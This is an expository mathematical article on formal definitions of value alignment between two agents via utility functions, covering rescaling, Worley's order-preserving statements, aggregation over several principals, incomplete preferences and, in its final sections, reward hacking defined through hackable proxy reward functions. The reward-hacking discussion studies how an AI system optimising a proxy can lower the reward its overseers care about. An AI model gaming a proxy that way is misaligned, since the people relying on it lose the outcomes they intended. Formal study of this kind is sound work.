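# Formal definitions of value alignment between two agents via their utility functions

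## Utility functions and what can be compared between them

One agent is aligned with another when what it wants fits what the other wants, in a sense that has to be made exact. The term "value alignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence, where the first agent is a machine and the second is a person or humanity at large, but the relation can also hold between an employee and an employer, or between two machines. In what follows, A is the agent whose alignment is in question and H is the agent, human or not, with which A should be aligned.

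Most formal definitions of alignment start from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind an agent's choices. They describe each agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. These numbers carry less information than they appear to, so several natural ways of comparing A's numbers with H's are meaningless.

### Ranking sure outcomes

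An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. An agent *weakly prefers* one outcome to another if it finds the first at least as good as the second. It *strictly prefers* the first if it weakly prefers the first to the second but not the second to the first, and it is *indifferent* if it weakly prefers each to the other.

A utility function U represents these preferences if, for any two outcomes o and o′, U(o) ≤ U(o′) exactly when the agent finds o′ at least as good as o. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Transitive means that if the agent finds y at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, it also finds z at least as good as x. These conditions suffice because they allow the outcomes to be ordered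 from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and the places, numbered upward from the worst, can serve as utilities.

That procedure does not determine which numbers to use. Suppose H ranks four outcomes with w at the bottom, x and y tied above it, and z at the top. The numbers 0, 4, 4, 10 represent this ranking, and so do 1, 2, 2, 3 or −50, 0, 0, 1000. One can convert any of these lists into any other with an increasing transformation, a rule that preserves the order of the numbers. Utility that represents only the ranking is called *ordinal*.

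Averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One pair of prospects has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. If the two prospects in each pair are equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But 5 is the highest of the four numbers, so raising it to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged. The second pair then has the higher average, 5.

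### Gambles and cardinal utility

To say anything about how far apart two outcomes lie for an agent, one has to look at its preferences over gambles. A gamble, or lottery, yields outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that sum to one. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁U(o₁) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

With H's utilities at 0, 4, 4 and 10, an even chance of w or z has expected utility 5. If H ranks gambles by expected utility, H prefers that gamble to getting x for certain, which has utility 4.

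Utilities can also be derived from an agent's choices. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the utility of an outcome by finding a gamble between a better and a worse outcome that the agent likes equally well. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. Each number in the second set is four times the corresponding number in the first, plus one.

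Two utility functions represent the same preferences over gambles exactly when one is a *positive affine transformation* of the other, meaning U′ = aU + b for some positive number a and constant b. Such a transformation preserves preferences because the probabilities in a gamble sum to one, so the expected utility of every gamble changes from EU to a·EU + b and the order of the gambles stays the same. Conversely, suppose U and U′ represent the same preferences. Any outcome between the worst and the best is as good as some gamble that gives the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. Since p depends only on the agent's preferences, it is the same for both functions, and each function places the outcome a fraction p of the way from its value for the worst outcome to its value for the best. Those two values therefore determine all the others, so U′ can differ from U only in its zero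 point and its unit. Utility with this much structure is called *cardinal*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that temperature works the same way: multiplying Celsius by 9/5 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit, and neither scale is the true one. Multiplying H by 3 and adding 5 turns 0, 4, 4, 10 into 5, 17, 17, 35. The zero has moved, and z no longer has two and a half times the utility of x. But the ratio between differences stays the same. The step from x to z is one and a half times the step from w to x on both scales (6 against 4, and 18 against 12).

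Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has a cardinal utility function if and only if its preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Under *continuity*, an outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between them. Under *independence*, if two gambles share a component, replacing it with the same alternative in both leaves the preference between them unchanged.

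People often violate independence. In a well-known example by the economist Maurice Allais, one option pays $2,400 whichever of 100 tickets comes up, while the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the $2,400 is removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. No utility function allows this, because both choices depend on whether 0.34·U($2,400) is greater than 0.33·U($2,500) + 0.01·U($0). So if H is a person, giving H a utility function is already an idealisation.

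The gambles so far came with known probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to choices where the agent has to rely on its own beliefs. If the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique probability function that represents its beliefs and a utility function that is again unique up to positive affine transformation. Two agents with the same utilities can therefore choose differently because their beliefs differ, but the definitions of value alignment concern the utilities.

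### One H and four candidates for A

The same example applies to all the definitions. H assigns utilities 0, 4, 4 and 10 to outcomes w, x, y and z, and there are four candidates for A.

| Agent | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Stretched agent | 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Tie-breaker | 0 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Indifferent agent | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Spiked agent | 11 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

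The stretched agent ranks the four outcomes exactly as H does, but it puts x and y four fifths of the way up from w to z, where H puts them two fifths of the way up. Its utilities are equivalent to H's as ordinal utilities but not as cardinal ones, because the stretched agent prefers x to the even chance of w or z, while H prefers the even chance. The tie-breaker agrees with H except that it slightly prefers y to x. The indifferent agent has no preference between any of the outcomes, including w and z. The spiked agent values x, y and z as H does but puts w, H's worst outcome, above all three.

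Each row is one of many that represent the same agent equally well. Rescaling one row while leaving the others unchanged does not alter that agent's preferences.

### Two definitions that fail

The simplest proposal is that A is aligned with H when the two have the same utility function, U_A = U_H. Suppose both assign utilities of 0, 4, 4 and 10 to the same four outcomes, so the equation holds. Multiplying A's utilities by 3 and adding 5 gives 5, 17, 17 and 35. A would still make all the same choices, but the equation no longer holds. Under this definition, whether A counts as aligned depends on which numbers are used to represent its preferences.

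Requiring only that U_A = aU_H + b, for some positive a and some b, fixes this fault. The condition now holds exactly when A and H have the same preferences over all gambles, and rescaling does not affect it. But it is still too strict. H is indifferent between x and y, so when the tie-breaker chooses among the four sure outcomes, its preference for y does not make H worse off, yet the condition excludes it. Any real A is likely to have some preferences about things H is indifferent to (a machine might have them about the details of its own workings), and if a definition counted all of these as misalignment, almost no two agents would be aligned.

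A looser proposal is that A should value every outcome at least as much as H does: U_A(o) ≥ U_H(o) for every outcome o. In the table, the stretched agent and the tie-breaker satisfy this. So does the spiked agent, even though its favourite outcome is H's worst, because it assigns that outcome 11 to H's 0 and its other numbers equal H's. The indifferent agent fails because its 7 for z is less than H's 10, but it passes if 3 is added to its whole row. Even an agent that wants the exact opposite of what H wants, with utilities 0, −4, −4, −10, can be made to pass. Adding 20 gives 20, 16, 16, 10, each at least as high as H's. With finitely many outcomes, adding a large enough constant to any agent's utilities makes it pass, and subtracting a large enough constant makes it fail.

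The inequality compares numbers that have no common zero or unit. Suppose two people both rank the three holidays as above and are both indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 gamble. Their utility functions can then be identical. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the options may range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Preferences over gambles do not distinguish these cases, so they do not show that one person values Cardiff more than the other does. Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, argued that there is a natural way to make such comparisons, but it requires an addition to the theory of gambles.

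The proposal would fail even if every row in the table had the same zero and unit, because the spiked agent would still pass while preferring w to every other outcome. The inequality constrains how high A's utilities are, but H cares mainly about which outcomes A would choose over others.

A comparison of two utility functions must therefore either use only properties that rescaling doesn't change or fix the scale first. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) fixes the scale by mapping each function to one standard member of its family, then measures the distance between the results. This mapping is called a *normalisation*. It makes the distance well defined, but it is harder to establish whether it also captures how strongly each agent cares.

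### What a definition is for

H may want to know whether to delegate a choice to A. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, if both maximise expected utility, H prefers to delegate every decision in the range under consideration only if H regards A as aligned in a conditional sense, meaning that given what A believes and values, H's own beliefs and preferences would agree with A's. This is a strong condition, and a weaker one may be enough for a narrower range of decisions. For example, H can safely let the spiked agent choose among x, y and z, but H gets its worst outcome once w is available. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) compares degrees of misalignment. It counts one agent as more misaligned than another if the interval on which it disagrees with the delegating party strictly contains the other's,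 and proves that greater misalignment never raises that party's payoff from delegating and sometimes lowers it.

A second use is predicting conflict, which requires knowing where each agent would work to prevent what the other wants. A third is checking a machine before relying on it. An examiner who sees only the machine's choices can learn at most its preferences, so the examiner cannot test whether the machine meets a definition that depends on the scale of its utility function.

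These uses suggest five questions to put to any proposed definition:

- Is it reflexive? Every agent should count as aligned with itself.
- Is it symmetric, so that if A is aligned with H, H is also aligned with A? This is not obviously desirable. An employee can serve an employer's aims without the employer caring about the employee's.
- Is it transitive? If H delegates to A and A delegates to a third agent, H would like alignment at each step to guarantee alignment from end to end.
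- Is it a matter of degree, or does it only sort agents into aligned and not aligned?
- Is it stable under rescaling, so that rewriting either agent's utilities in an equally good form leaves the verdict as it was?

Literal equality of the numbers is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, but it does not allow for degrees and can fail when the utilities are rescaled. The inequality has the same two defects, and it is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric. The repaired equation, which allows for a change of scale, is reflexive, symmetric, transitive and stable, and lacks only degrees. However, it also excludes the tie-breaker, so having most of these properties is not enough to recommend a definition.

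## Alignment as keeping the other agent's ranking of outcomes

A definition of alignment that compares only how two agents rank outcomes does not depend on the scale of their utility functions, whereas the equation U_A = U_H and the inequality U_A(o) ≥ U_H(o) do. Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, announced a formal statement of what it means to align an AI with human values. The first two versions of that statement, Statements 1 and 2, compare rankings. The series of posts *Formal Alignment* explains that the purpose of exact wording is to verify mathematically whether a proposed method would achieve alignment.

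### Worley's formula and his aims

Worley wanted A to prefer an outcome o to another outcome o′ whenever H does, and to be free to prefer either when H has no preference. He also required that A never prefer o to o′ when H prefers o′ to o, but this follows from the first aim.

Statement 1 is meant to capture these aims. A is aligned with H over a set of outcomes X if, for all outcomes o and o′ in X,

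U_H(o) ≤ U_H(o′) implies U_A(o) ≤ U_A(o′)

Statement 2 is the same condition without utility functions. If H finds o′ at least as good as o (o ≼_H o′), then so does A (o ≼_A o′). The two statements are equivalent when both agents have utility functions. Because both statements concern weak preferences, they define the *weak form* of order-preserving alignment, in which A's ranking follows H's.

The weak form fails both aims. H assigns 4 to both x and y, so U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) and U_H(y) ≤ U_H(x) are both true. The formula then requires U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) and U_A(y) ≤ U_A(x), so A must also be indifferent between x and y. The same holds for every pair between which H is indifferent. The tie-breaker, which slightly prefers y, therefore does not count as aligned, although it should under the second aim.

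The indifferent agent satisfies the weak form, although it fails the first aim. It assigns 7 to everything, so U_A(o) ≤ U_A(o′) is true for every pair. It therefore counts as aligned with every agent, including one whose ranking is the opposite of H's. The weak form does guarantee that A never strictly prefers o to o′ when H strictly prefers o′ to o. The spiked agent violates this guarantee because it puts w above x.

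The weak form holds exactly when U_A is a non-decreasing function of U_H, meaning that there is a rule f with U_A(o) = f(U_H(o)) for every outcome o, and f never gives a lower number for a higher input. If the weak form holds, outcomes with the same utility for H have the same utility for A, so f can send each of H's utilities to the one number that A assigns to those outcomes. The weak form also ensures that when one of H's utilities is higher than another, f does not give it a lower number. Conversely, if U_A = f(U_H) and f is non-decreasing, then U_H(o) ≤ U_H(o′) implies U_A(o) ≤ U_A(o′).

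For the stretched agent, f sends 0 to 0, 4 to 8 and 10 to 10. For the indifferent agent, f sends everything to 7. No such f exists for the tie-breaker, because it would have to send 4 to both 4 and 5.

According to Worley, the main objection in early replies to the proposal was to his assumption that any AI worth aligning would be conscious. Statements 1 and 2 do not depend on that assumption. When a reader asked for a definition in simple terms, he answered that people should design AI that values what humans value, and should be able to believe that it does. The early replies did not address the formula itself.

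### The strict and two-way forms

Replacing both inequalities with strict ones repairs both faults. In the *strict form*, A is aligned with H if, for all o and o′,

U_H(o) < U_H(o′) implies U_A(o) < U_A(o′)

This formula expresses the first aim. It also meets the second, because it does not constrain pairs between which H is indifferent. The tie-breaker now passes. The indifferent agent fails because it does not share H's preference for z over w.

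The strict form turns out to be the weak form with the two agents exchanged. An implication is true exactly when its contrapositive is, and the contrapositive of the strict form is

U_A(o′) ≤ U_A(o) implies U_H(o′) ≤ U_H(o)

This is Statement 1 with A and H swapped. In Worley's formula, H's weak preferences imply A's, but his aims require the converse. The strict form therefore holds exactly when U_H is a non-decreasing function of U_A. For the tie-breaker, this function maps 0 to 0, both 4 and 5 to 4, and 10 to 10.

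The *two-way form* requires the two rankings to be identical, so that U_H(o) ≤ U_H(o′) if and only if U_A(o) ≤ U_A(o′). It holds exactly when both the weak and the strict form do. Equivalently, U_A is an increasing function of U_H.

| Agent | Weak form | Strict form | Two-way form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched agent | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Tie-breaker | Not aligned | Aligned | Not aligned |
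| Indifferent agent | Aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Spiked agent | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |

If ties are allowed, there are 75 ways to rank four outcomes. Four of them are aligned with H in the weak form. These are H's own ranking, the one that ties w, x and y, the one that ties x, y and z, and the one that ties all four outcomes. Three are aligned in the strict form, namely H's own ranking and the two that break the tie between x and y. Only H's own ranking meets both definitions. If neither agent ever has ties, all three forms are equivalent.

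The difference matters when A picks one of its favourites from a finite feasible set, the outcomes that can be brought about. Under the strict form, A's pick is also one of H's favourites. If H strictly preferred another feasible outcome, A would too, and would not have made that pick. Under the weak form, each of H's favourites is among A's favourites, but A may have others, so the indifferent agent may pick w when z is available.

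The converse is also true. Suppose that, whenever A chooses between two outcomes, every outcome it might pick is one of H's favourites of the two. If H strictly prefers o′ to o, then A can only pick o′ from that pair, so A strictly prefers o′ too. The strict form therefore holds exactly when H loses nothing by letting A choose from any finite set of sure outcomes. This guarantee does not extend to gambles. The stretched agent passes all three tests, yet it disagrees with H about the even chance of w or z.

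### Logical properties

All three forms are reflexive, because replacing A with H in any of the formulas gives a statement of the form "p implies p" or "p if and only if p".

The weak and strict forms are not symmetric. In the weak form, the indifferent agent is aligned with H, but H is not aligned with the indifferent agent, because the indifferent agent finds w at least as good as z and H does not. In the strict form, the tie-breaker is aligned with H, but H is not aligned with the tie-breaker, because H does not share its preference for y over x. The two-way form is symmetric because "if and only if" holds in both directions.

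All three forms of alignment (strict, weak and two-way) are transitive. In the strict form, for example, if C is aligned with A and A with H, then whenever H strictly prefers o′ to o, so does A, and therefore so does C. Alignment therefore holds along a chain of delegation, but the weak form guarantees little. Suppose H assigns four outcomes utilities of 0, 4, 4 and 10, the next agent assigns them 0, 4, 4 and 4, and the last assigns 4 to all of them. Each agent is weakly aligned with the one before it, but the last has none of H's preferences. In the strict form, every agent in the chain keeps all of H's strict preferences, though it may add its own.

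Alignment over a set of outcomes also implies alignment over every subset, because each formula must hold for all pairs in the set, including all pairs in the subset.

Alignment over two sets of outcomes does not guarantee alignment over their union. Over {x, y, z}, the spiked agent has the same utilities as H, so it is aligned with H in all three forms. It is also aligned over {w}, where there is nothing to compare. Over all four outcomes, it fails all three forms. Alignment over the union can fail even when the two sets share an outcome. Suppose A assigns 4 to w, 0 to x and 10 to z. A agrees with H over {w, z} and over {x, z}, since both agents rank z highest in each set, but H prefers x to w and A prefers w to x.

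| Property | Weak form | Strict form | Two-way form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric | No | No | Yes |
| Transitive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inherited by subsets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preserved when sets are joined | No | No | No |
| Stable under rescaling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allows for degrees | No | No | No |

The failure for joined sets means that an examiner who checks A on two batches of outcomes separately learns nothing about pairs with one outcome from each batch. If all the outcomes are in one list and H has no ties, the examiner only needs to check the pairs of neighbours in H's ranking. With 100 outcomes, that is 99 pairs out of 4,950. If A agrees with H on those 99, it also agrees on the rest, because A's preferences are transitive.

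A more serious limitation is that the strict form doesn't allow for degrees of alignment. An agent that reverses one pair out of 4,950 fails it, just as an agent with the opposite ranking does. How much H cares about the pair makes no difference either, because a ranking doesn't show strength of preference.

### Alignment with two agents at once

An agent A may have to serve two others, H₁ and H₂. Under the strict form, A can be aligned with both only if they never strictly disagree. If H₁ strictly prefers o′ to o and H₂ strictly prefers o to o′, A would have to strictly prefer each outcome to the other.

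If H₁ and H₂ never strictly disagree, some A is aligned with both. One such A has the utility function U_A = U_H₁ + U_H₂. Whenever H₁ or H₂ strictly prefers o′ to o, the other finds o′ at least as good, so the sum is higher for o′. For example, if H₁ has utilities 0, 4, 4, 10 for w, x, y and z, and H₂ has 0, 0, 3, 3, then A has 0, 4, 7, 13. A shares H₁'s preference for x over w, where H₂ is indifferent, and H₂'s preference for y over x, where H₁ is indifferent. The two utility functions don't need a common unit, because multiplying either by a positive number would change the sums but leave A aligned with both.

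Under the weak form, A can always be aligned with both H₁ and H₂, but it must be indifferent between any two outcomes on which their strict preferences are opposite. If H₁ prefers o′ to o and H₂ prefers o to o′, then alignment with H₁ requires U_A(o) ≤ U_A(o′) and alignment with H₂ requires U_A(o′) ≤ U_A(o), so U_A(o) = U_A(o′).

This indifference can spread to outcomes on which H₁ and H₂ agree. Suppose H₁ has the tie-breaker's utilities, 0, 4, 5, 10, and H₂ has 10, 4, 5, 0. They disagree about w and z, so A must be indifferent between those two. But H₁ ranks x and y between w and z, so the weak form gives

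U_A(w) ≤ U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) ≤ U_A(z) = U_A(w)

and all four must be equal. Both H₁ and H₂ prefer y to x, yet A cannot.

Real groups of people disagree about many things, so the strict form would usually rule out alignment with all of them, and the weak form would often allow only agents with few or no preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes aggregation as the dominant approach to this problem. Under this approach, an AI aligned with several people should act to satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. Letting one person's strong preference outweigh another's weak one requires comparing the strength of their preferences, and rankings don't contain that information.

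A more modest option is to treat H₁ and H₂ as a single H that finds o′ at least as good as o only when both of them do. In the last example, this joint H's only strict preference is for y over x, and any A that shares it is aligned in the strict form. But the joint H's preferences are incomplete, because it doesn't rank w against z, or most of the other pairs.

### Incomplete and cyclic preferences

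Statement 2 covers cases like this because it does not assume that H has a utility function. Worley introduced it because people often lack rational preferences and an AI with limited computing power can only approximate them. Other work still assumes a complete ranking. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines an agent's value system as a weak order, which is a complete and transitive ranking that allows ties.

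Suppose that H still puts w at the bottom and z at the top but cannot compare x with y, which might be two careers with very different attractions. Neither x ≼_H y nor y ≼_H x is true, so Statement 2 places no condition on how A ranks them, and the tie-breaker satisfies it. If H were indifferent between x and y, both would be true and the tie-breaker would not satisfy it. Statement 2 thus gives A the freedom that Worley wanted only where H cannot compare two outcomes, not where H finds them equally good.

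An observer may find it hard to tell whether H is indifferent between x and y or unable to compare them, because in either case H may sometimes choose x and sometimes y. One test is to make x slightly better. An indifferent H will then prefer x, while an H who could not compare the two may still be unable to.

Incomplete preferences matter for machines that learn from human choices. In a common method of training language models, people pick the better of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to the machine, because someone who picks at random will sometimes reverse an earlier choice. In their model, the machine can act, do nothing or defer to the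 person. It always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but it stays under the supervision of an imperfectly rational one only if it accounts for its uncertainty about the person's utilities. They conclude that such models should drop the assumption of completeness.

The strict form also works when H's ranking is incomplete, provided it is stated directly as the condition that A strictly prefers o′ to o whenever H does. It is then no longer equivalent to the weak form with the agents exchanged, which says that o ≼_A o′ implies o ≼_H o′. Under that exchanged form, if A could compare every pair of outcomes, H would have to be able to compare every pair too.

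If H's preferences are transitive and there are finitely many outcomes, there is always an A with a utility function that is aligned with H in the strict form. We can construct the function by giving the lowest number to any outcome that H does not strictly prefer to another remaining one, then repeating with the rest, using higher numbers each time. But there may be many such agents, and they can disagree about any pair that H cannot compare. If H cannot compare any two outcomes, every agent is aligned with H under both Statement 2 and the strict form. The guarantee about choices is also weaker. H never strictly prefers another feasible outcome to A's pick, but H may be unable to say that the pick is at least as good as the alternatives.

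Suppose H's strict preferences form a cycle, with y preferred to x, z to y, and x to z. If A has a utility function, Statement 2 gives U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) ≤ U_A(z) ≤ U_A(x), so A must be indifferent among all three. The strict form requires U_A(x) < U_A(y) < U_A(z) < U_A(x), which is impossible, so no agent with a utility function is aligned with this H in the strict sense.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, offers a definition of an aligned AI that treats cycles differently. Li's main subject is a proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem that a computer can check, and the definition is written in the same formal language. The AI's preferences have to satisfy the axioms of that theorem, but the human's do not. According to Li's commentary, if the human prefers p to everything to which the human prefers q, the AI should prefer p to q. (Here p and q are lotteries, which include sure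 outcomes.)

If "prefers" means "finds at least as good" throughout, and the human's preferences are reflexive and transitive, this rule is equivalent to Statement 2. The two differ in the cycle. There, H finds x at least as good as x and z, y at least as good as y and x, and z at least as good as z and y. None of these lists contains another, so if these are the only options, the rule allows A any ranking of the three. This seems better than forcing A to be indifferent, since H's preferences within a cycle give A no consistent ranking to follow.

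However, Li's code does not match the commentary. The code requires the AI to find p at least as good as q whenever the human prefers q to everything they consider worse than p. If the human's ranking is complete and transitive, this is the weak form applied to the reverse of that ranking. A proof checker cannot detect this kind of mismatch, because it only checks that proofs follow from the definitions as written.

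The code also has a safety condition, which requires that for every lottery with some risk of a catastrophic outcome, there is a lottery that the AI finds at least as good. This is always true, because every lottery is at least as good as itself. An AI that is indifferent between all lotteries, including those certain to lead to catastrophe, therefore satisfies the whole definition, whichever direction the rule about human preferences takes. Requiring a strictly better lottery would exclude that AI, but would only stop an AI from having a catastrophic outcome among its favourites.

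## Extending the ranking to gambles and policies

An agent can rank sure outcomes as H does but rank gambles differently. Given a choice between x for certain and an even chance of w or z, H takes the gamble (expected utility 5 against 4), while the stretched agent takes x (8 against 5).

The natural repair is to apply the same formulas to gambles, counting a sure outcome as a gamble with probability 1. For all gambles g and g′, the weak form then requires that

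EU_H(g) ≤ EU_H(g′) implies EU_A(g) ≤ EU_A(g′)

and the strict form has < in both places. Both conditions become far more demanding.

### The weak form over gambles

If the weak form holds for all gambles over finitely many outcomes, then U_A = aU_H + b for some a ≥ 0 and b. If H is indifferent between all outcomes, A must be too, so a = 0 works. Otherwise, let w be H's worst outcome, z its best and o any outcome.

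1. H likes o exactly as much as a gamble that gives z with probability p and w otherwise, where p = (U_H(o) − U_H(w)) / (U_H(z) − U_H(w)).
2. The weak form applies in both directions, so A must also be indifferent between o and this gamble. Therefore U_A(o) = U_A(w) + p(U_A(z) − U_A(w)).
3. Substituting for p gives U_A(o) = aU_H(o) + b, with a = (U_A(z) − U_A(w)) / (U_H(z) − U_H(w)) and b = U_A(w) − aU_H(w). Neither number depends on o.
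4. H prefers z to w, so the weak form gives U_A(w) ≤ U_A(z), and a cannot be negative.

In the example, H is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives z with probability 2/5 and w otherwise, so A's utility for x must lie two fifths of the way from its utility for w to its utility for z. The stretched agent fails because it puts x four fifths of the way. The indifferent agent passes, with a = 0 and b = 7. Any positive a gives an agent with H's preferences over gambles, so the weak form admits only such agents and agents that are indifferent among all outcomes.

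This is the one-person case of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. In the statement by Mongin (1994), several individuals and a social planner all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the planner is indifferent whenever all the individuals are. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant, u = Σaᵢuᵢ + b. Some weights may be negative, but *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* rules this out for a planner who finds one gamble at least as good as another whenever every individual does. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) draws the consequence that if all the individuals share one utility function, the planner must have it too. (This leaves aside changes of scale and a planner who is indifferent to everything.)

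Gambles also make it harder to align A with two agents at once. On sure outcomes, an A that adds up the utilities of H₁ (0, 4, 4, 10) and H₂ (0, 0, 3, 3) is aligned with both in the strict form. But H₁ prefers an even chance of w or z to y (expected utility 5 against 4), while H₂ prefers y (3 against 1.5), so no A can share both preferences. If A only has to follow H₁ and H₂ where they agree, then under Harsanyi's theorem its utility can be any weighted sum of theirs with nonnegative weights.

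### The strict form over gambles

On sure outcomes, the strict form lets the tie-breaker prefer y to x. A gamble that gives x with probability 99% and z with probability 1% has expected utility 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.06 for both agents. H prefers this gamble to y, which H values at 4, but the tie-breaker prefers y, which it values at 5, so the strict form fails once gambles are included.

The same construction works for any tie, provided H is not indifferent to everything. Suppose H is indifferent between g and g′ and A strictly prefers g′. If H likes some third gamble better than these two, mixing any small chance of it into g makes H prefer the mixture to g′. A's expected utility changes very little if the chance is small enough, so A still prefers g′. If H likes nothing better, it must like something less, and mixing a small enough chance of that into g′ makes H prefer g while A still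 prefers the mixture.

So under the strict form, A must be indifferent wherever H is. The weak form then holds as well, which gives U_A = aU_H + b, and a must be positive because A has to share H's preference for z over w. Extending the more permissive strict form to all gambles therefore gives the same equation that seemed too strict as a definition because it excluded the tie-breaker.

The proof assumes that A has a utility function. An agent without one can satisfy the strict form over all gambles and still break ties its own way. One example is an agent that always maximises H's expected utility and uses its own preference for y over x only to break exact ties. It prefers y to x, but it would give up y for a gamble between x and z with any chance of z, however small. Its preferences violate continuity, because it ranks y between x and z but no gamble between x and z is exactly as good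 to it as y.

H never loses more than 1 from a failure in this kind of choice, because the tie-breaker refuses to swap y for x with an added chance of z only while that chance is below 1/6. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves a general result about near-agreement. For a single H, suppose that whenever H finds g at least as good as g′, A's expected utility for g is at most ε below its expected utility for g′. Then U_A lies within ε/2 of some aU_H + b with a ≥ 0, and the converse also holds.

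For the tie-breaker, ε is 1, and U_H + 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the tie-breaker's utilities. For the stretched agent, ε is 4, and U_H + 2 is always within 2 of its utilities. The stretched agent therefore departs further from H over gambles, even though it ranks sure outcomes exactly as H does and the tie-breaker does not. However, ε is in A's units, so multiplying all of A's utilities by 100 also multiplies ε by 100. Nascimento notes that the measure changes when A's utilities are rescaled but not when H's are.

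### Reward functions and policies

Many agents make a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do next. The standard model of this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The world is in one of finitely many states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A *reward function* R gives a number R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action, and is *stationary* if those probabilities depend only on the current state. The return is the sum of the rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *expected return* J(π) is the average return from following π.

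Expected return behaves much like expected utility, since

J(π) = Σ R(s, a)F(s, a)

where F(s, a), the *visit count*, is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. The visit counts weight the rewards just as probabilities weight utilities.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, used this model to ask when a machine can safely optimise a proxy, a function that stands in for the one H really cares about. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

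J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and *unhackable* otherwise. For an unhackable pair, switching to a policy with a higher expected return on one function never lowers the expected return on the other. The definition is still in use. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it to language models, where the policy is the model itself and J is the average reward over prompts and the model's answers.

Unhackability rules out only strict disagreement, so it is looser than both the weak and strict forms. Over the four sure outcomes, an agent with utilities 0, 0, 1, 1 fails the weak form because it breaks H's tie between x and y, and fails the strict form because it is indifferent between w and x, but it never reverses any of H's preferences. The relation is symmetric but not transitive, because a constant reward function is unhackable with every other reward function.

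### Why almost no pairs are unhackable

Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same expected return, and call two reward functions *equivalent* if they rank the policies identically. Their main theorem implies that two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stationary policies only if at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also omits equivalent pairs when it summarizes the finding as "essentially no unhackable pairs".

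The argument is simplest if policies may also depend on the past. An agent can then toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow, so policies mix just as gambles do. If two nontrivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose that a policy π lies a fraction α of the way from worst to best under J₁ and a different fraction β under J₂. Consider a mixture that follows the best policy with a probability halfway between α and β, and the worst policy otherwise. One function ranks this mixture above π and the other ranks it below, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. For example, x lies 0.4 of the way from worst to best for H and 0.8 of the way for the stretched agent. A 0.6 chance of z is worth 6 to both, which is more than x is worth to H and less than x is worth to the stretched agent.

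Stationary policies do not mix this way, because an agent without memory cannot stick to the result of a coin toss. In the paper's hallway example, choosing once between "always go left" and "always go right" differs from choosing afresh at every step. The proof for stationary policies therefore uses visit counts. If a policy gives every action positive probability, small adjustments to it can move its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Both expected returns are linear in the visit counts, so their contours are straight. If the contours of J₁ and J₂ cross, some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

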